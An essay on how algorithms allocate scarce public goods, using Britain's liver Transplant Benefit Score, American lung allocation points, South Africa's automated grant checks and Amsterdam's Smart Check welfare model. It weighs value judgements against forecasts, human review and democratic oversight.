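British livers used to go mostly to the transplant centre for the area where the donor died, and doctors there chose the patient. Since 2018, a program has offered most livers from brain-dead adult donors to named patients on a national list. Some groups, such as patients who need a liver within days, come first. For most of the other adults, the program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, and six about the donor. The score is a treatment effect, calculated as the patient's expected survival with this liver minus their expected survival without a transplant.

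Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources*, describes institutions that give priority to the people who are worst off, those who would end up best off, or those who would gain most. Most countries have ranked liver patients mainly by urgency, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* Das notes that treating the sickest first may produce worse results overall, but that people might fear being abandoned if the sickest weren't treated first.

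In Britain, a working group set up in 2013 was told to find the liver allocation system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking patients by benefit did well on both measures in simulations, and the group recommended it in 2014. The main value judgement was already in the instructions, which covered deaths and length of survival but not how ill patients felt while they waited or how young they were.

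The score also covers only the next five years. Longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups. Two invented patients illustrate the effect.

| | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years expected out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Years expected out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
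| Gain that the score counts | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Gain over the patient's whole life | 24 | 11 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. Someone who would probably survive most of the five years without a transplant can gain little time within that period.

This limit arose from a lack of data, but keeping it now that more data exist is partly a value judgement about whether later years should count. On some views a longer horizon would not be fairer, because the 62-year-old is closer to death, and forecasts become less certain over longer periods. The patient groups also quote a more serious criticism from a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues. The score predicted more benefit for older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list than for many younger patients with severe disease. This prediction is hard to believe,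 and giving those older patients priority would be hard to defend.

Some livers are allocated without the score. For each liver, the program makes a random draw, with a 10% chance of offering it to people with "variant syndromes" in order of waiting time. The 10% reflects these patients' share of new registrations. One such patient had an itch so severe that she could hardly sleep. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to transplant centres, where doctors choose the patient. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often appears in a person's twenties or thirties, says this has been a lifeline for some people with the disease, because doctors can help patients whom the score disadvantages.

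NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. A formal review then proposed much larger changes. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft from September 2025, the reviewers wanted a score based on need, a role for quality of life, an appeals process, and no unadjusted use of age. In Das's terms, these changes would move Britain from helping those who gain most towards helping the worst off. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of Attia's co-authors, would help lead the changes. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

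The same organisation also had trouble with a much simpler rule, which people had set without using a forecast. Children who needed a heart ranked behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and they waited five times as long. After pressure from doctors and families, the organisation announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following week, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports.

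### Points for American lungs

American hospitals used to allocate lungs by zone. Suitable patients within a set distance of the donor came before anyone just outside it, even someone much sicker. In March 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the country's transplant rules, replaced the zones with "continuous distribution". Each patient now gets a single score out of 100. The example below uses the maximum points the network adopted for each aim, but the two patients are invented.

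| Aim | Maximum | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Biological disadvantages, such as a blood type that few donors match | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Access, for children and past living donors | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 36.5 | 35 |

Maya comes first. If the network had allowed 20 points for urgency and 30 for survival, Maya would have 36 and Leo 38, with no change in anyone's prognosis. The old lung score did weight the two unequally, counting urgency twice as heavily as survival after a transplant. The new score also gives every child 20 points for access, so a child with Leo's other results would have 55 and come well ahead of both adults. In the British liver score, by contrast, age matters only through its effect on the forecasts.

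The network invited transplant professionals, patients and other members of the public to compare the aims two at a time and say how much more one mattered than the other. A program turned their answers into weights. A committee compared the weights with simulations of who would get lungs and who would die waiting, and the network's board adopted the final version in December 2021.

Such an exercise has limits. Somebody can say that urgency matters more than travel without saying how many extra miles a plane should fly to reach a slightly sicker patient. The maximum points can also mislead, because an aim affects the ranking only to the extent that patients' scores on it differ. If almost everyone scored between 1 and 3 for urgency and between 5 and 20 for survival, survival would usually decide who came first, even though each aim carries a maximum of 25 points. The simulations helped by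 showing the committee what effects its weights would have.

The first version still contained an error. Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs are also compatible with every other blood type. Monitoring after the launch showed that type O patients were getting fewer transplants than before, and the network raised their points in September 2023. This was mainly a mistake of fact, since the board had meant to protect people with biological disadvantages but misjudged how many points that would take. It took about six months to correct. Extending the method to other organs has been slower, and in 2025 the network still allocated only lungs this way.

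### A bank deposit in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no money. It pays R370 a month (about $23), roughly half of what government statisticians estimate a person needs for food. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how officials automated the grant. Regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online. Software then checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and many of its decisions were final.

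The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that the target group was about 18.3 million people. The new regulations also lowered the income limit for some months, so the software did not cause the whole fall. But the checks were obviously flawed, because any deposit could count as income. If a woman with no earnings borrowed R700 from a cousin to repair her roof, her bank record would look as if she had been paid that amount.

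This failure did not require machine learning. The program looked up a number correctly, but officials had chosen a poor stand-in for income, much as the American hospital algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need. The strictness of the check also reflected a value judgement. A strict check saves money by refusing people who do not qualify, but it also refuses some who do, and they may go hungry. A government that considered wrongful refusal the worse mistake would have asked about a suspicious deposit before rejecting anyone. Applicants could appeal only online, which was little help to people without a phone or an internet connection.

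The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026.

This case makes it harder to argue that a ranking gets its authority from human choice. People in an elected government chose these criteria and published them as regulations, but the court still found that the process violated the rights to equality and social security. People may lack the authority to set some priorities, whether or not a computer applies them.

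### Amsterdam's fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than almost any other city to build a fair welfare algorithm, Smart Check, which was meant to flag applications that needed closer review. The city knew the dangers because Dutch officials had used automated risk profiling to accuse thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021. A joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* described the program in 2025.

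Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers trained it on earlier investigations. In tests, it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data until the difference had largely disappeared. ProPublica had applied the same standard, equal rates of wrongful flags, to COMPAS.

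In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding real problems. The city had hoped for fewer needless investigations, and it dropped the project later that year.

Reweighting can make error rates equal in old data, but they may not stay equal when the applicants change. The number of wrongly flagged people in any one group is also small in a pilot, so some of the new bias may have been chance. Either way, the city could not show that the model was fair or useful, so stopping was sensible.

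The failure was mostly factual, and the city kept its authority over the program because politicians had required a test and acted on the result. But while the developers focused on equal error rates, some of the people affected objected to the program for treating welfare applicants as suspects at all, and equal error rates could not resolve that objection. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advises the city and includes welfare recipients, opposed the project altogether.

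### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

If values and forecasts go wrong in different ways, one response is to assign them to different institutions. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the purest version of this in a paper first circulated in 2000, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare. Betting markets would then determine which policies served it.

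Suppose parliament has defined a health index from 0 to 100, and somebody proposes a new rule for allocating kidneys. Traders in two markets buy and sell an asset that will pay £1 for each point on the index in ten years' time. One market cancels all trades unless the government adopts the rule, and the other cancels them if it does. If the asset trades at £64 in the first market and £61 in the second, traders expect a higher index with the rule, so the rule becomes law. People with useful knowledge have a reason to trade on it, while people who only feel strongly about the rule will lose money.

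One objection is that the prices can reflect a correlation rather than the effect of the rule. Suppose everyone expects the government to adopt the rule only if hospitals first receive a large sum of money, which would save many lives by itself. Traders would then pay more for the asset in the first market even if the rule were useless. The government could reduce the problem by deciding a few cases at random, but few legislatures would want to pass laws that way.

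Critics also worry that rich traders could push prices towards the policy they favour. Hanson replies that these traders would lose money to better-informed ones, who would move the prices back. His reply is plausible for a large market, but less so for a market on a question that only a few transplant specialists understand.

The most serious difficulty with Hanson's plan is in its voting half. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can't say how much they value one thing against another except by choosing between particular policies. A committee member may say that survival matters as much as urgency, then see a simulation in which more people die waiting and change her mind. Representatives could revise the index in the same way. But anyone who disliked a policy it favoured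 would then have a reason to dispute the index, and the policy disputes that the markets were meant to settle would continue as disputes about measurement.

### Delegation under a stated principle

Legislatures have long handed decisions to bodies that know more than they do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to American administrative law, the rules for government agencies, for lessons about delegating to AI. He writes about regulating AI, but a hospital board could use the same approach. Congress may delegate power if it gives an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit on major questions. The agency has to consult the public and give its real reasons, not ones it makes up afterwards. These procedures let courts supervise experts even when judges could not do the experts' work.

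American organ allocation already follows this pattern. Federal regulations require the transplant network to make the best use of donated organs and to avoid favouring patients because of where they live, and the network must consult the public before it changes its policies. The rule against favouring patients by location helps explain why the network abolished the zones for lungs.

A stated principle can still leave most of the choice open. The British working group was clearly told to minimise deaths and maximise survival, but its instructions did not specify how many years of survival should outweigh a death, or whether the sixth year should count. Judges have rarely demanded much more of Congress, and the US Supreme Court has hardly ever struck down a law for lacking an intelligible principle since 1935. The procedures therefore matter more than the principle. A program can easily show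 a liver patient that she scored 1.2 and somebody else scored 2.1, but she is owed a reason for the five-year limit, which only the people who keep that limit can give her.

Caputo would not let anyone delegate certain decisions, such as how much risk a society will accept. For organs, the relative weight of urgency, survival and youth seems a good candidate for the same rule. An algorithm could still draft several sets of weights and show the consequences of each, as the simulations did for lungs.

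### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Many institutions keep a person in the process to check each result. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the intended oversight.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Similarly, Narayanan cites a study of American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, in which only 10% did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those few seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked.

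Reviewers can sometimes notice a hidden fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical error caused a child-welfare program to display some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the error. The workers could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, which a reviewer who sees only the program's output cannot do.

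Judges also override some risk scores because of their values rather than to predict better. Narayanan describes research in which judges departed from the scores because they thought younger defendants were less to blame. Young people reoffend more often on average, so a study that counts only correct predictions will record these decisions as errors. A judge who accepts the forecast but rejects its use is correcting a value judgement, and human reviewers may be more useful for this than for checking forecasts. Reviewers can also introduce new differences in how defendants are treated. When Kentucky gave judges risk scores, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than those in racially mixed cities. White defendants therefore benefited more overall, even though Black and white defendants in the same county were affected similarly.

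A reviewer's authority matters as much as her skill. A British surgeon can refuse a liver that the program offers to a named patient, but she cannot give it to a different patient on her own list. Her review therefore protects the patient ranked first from an unsuitable organ without helping a younger patient whom the program never ranks first.

The law relies heavily on human review. The European Union gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and its Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions if people can contest them and obtain human intervention, but it sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of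 systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. The United States has no general federal right to a human decision.

### Bringing trade-offs into the open

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make unfairness easier to find. An employer who rejects a Black applicant may not know her own motives, and nobody can rerun her decision with a white applicant. Investigators can rerun a program repeatedly and look up what it was designed to maximise and which data it used. They can also calculate how much of one aim a different version would sacrifice for another. The argument holds only if the law makes organisations keep these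 records and show them to investigators.

The liver score supports them, because it was a formula and Attia and colleagues could work out how a patient's age affected the score. When doctors at each centre chose the patient, a researcher could have counted who received livers but could not have tested what those doctors would have decided if the same patient had been 30 years older. Human discretion has also hidden some ugly priorities. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients in the 1960s and relied heavily on judgements of social worth that reflected its members' own values and biases.

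But people may not understand a formula even when it is public. The patient groups asked for an independent review of the score because they found the weight given to each factor unclear, and the reviewers later proposed a tool for people to calculate their own scores. Narayanan argues that algorithms have made organ allocation more utilitarian, with more emphasis on total benefit and less on other moral claims, without much public awareness or debate. That is a little too sweeping, since British officials discussed the principles at annual meetings with patient groups and the American network consulted the public about lung allocation. However, neither exercise reached most of the people who might one day need an organ, and the British meetings did not prevent the complaints about age.

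The South African case shows that openness alone does not protect people. The regulations were public, and the software's checks on bank accounts were no secret. Challenging the regulations still took a lawsuit, and by August 2026, three years after the claimants went to court, the appeal was only reaching a hearing.

### Looking at the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that whether people are treated fairly depends on the whole organisation: who sets the policy, what caseworkers do with a score, how people appeal, and how much money there is. He calls it a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair in isolation, even if its formula is well documented. He wants researchers to study how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", and he thinks disputes about how far to redress inequality belong in democratic politics, not in scholarship.

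An agency can sometimes help more people by spending money on grants instead of a more accurate model. Suppose it has R1 million for grants of R1,000 each. It could spend R200,000 on a better model and give 800 grants, 90% of which reach people in real need. Or it could use a crude rule and give 1,000 grants, 75% of which do. The crude rule would reach 750 people in need and the better model only 720. These figures are invented, but Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that this can happen under certain conditions. A test of accuracy alone would favour the better model, even though it helps fewer people. This matters less for allocating livers, because money saved by using a simpler score would not by itself produce more donors.

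Narayanan also argues that caseworkers use unusual cases to work out what the policy ought to mean, whereas a conventional model only classifies each case. In 2025 he thought that programs able to explain their decisions, hear appeals and pass on the cases they could not handle were still some way off. Language models have improved quickly since then, so this part of his argument may not last. His point about politics would still hold, because even a program that explained its reasons perfectly to a rejected applicant would be applying an income test that somebody else had chosen.

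His proposals leave a tension that he partly recognises. Following Lindblom, he says officials discover their values by choosing between policies, but he also wants a program's goals to be explicit so that the public can oversee them. He proposes settling the goals while building and testing the model instead of beforehand. The American lung committee did something like this. Settling goals this way takes longer than writing down an objective, and those affected have to be present when the choices come up, not only consulted before the work begins.

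Ben Green's book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) turns a similar view into a method for data scientists, in which they judge an algorithm by what happens when people use it. He contrasts this with "algorithmic formalism", the usual way of teaching and practising data science, which relies on measures such as accuracy and fairness scores. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green traces the idea to a summer project in Memphis. His team built a model to predict which run-down properties the city should repair or demolish. The city had no money to act on the predictions, and the website that displayed them soon stopped working because nobody could maintain it.

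Defenders of formal methods can answer that somebody still has to measure whether a program works, as Amsterdam did by comparing error rates. Green's approach includes such tests, but in the setting where people will use the program, which is where Smart Check failed. It also draws attention to work that no fairness criterion covers, such as maintaining a system. PSC Support said British transplant specialists had agreed on changes to the liver scheme that were still not in place more than five years later. It asked for computer systems that could be adjusted when people changed their minds.
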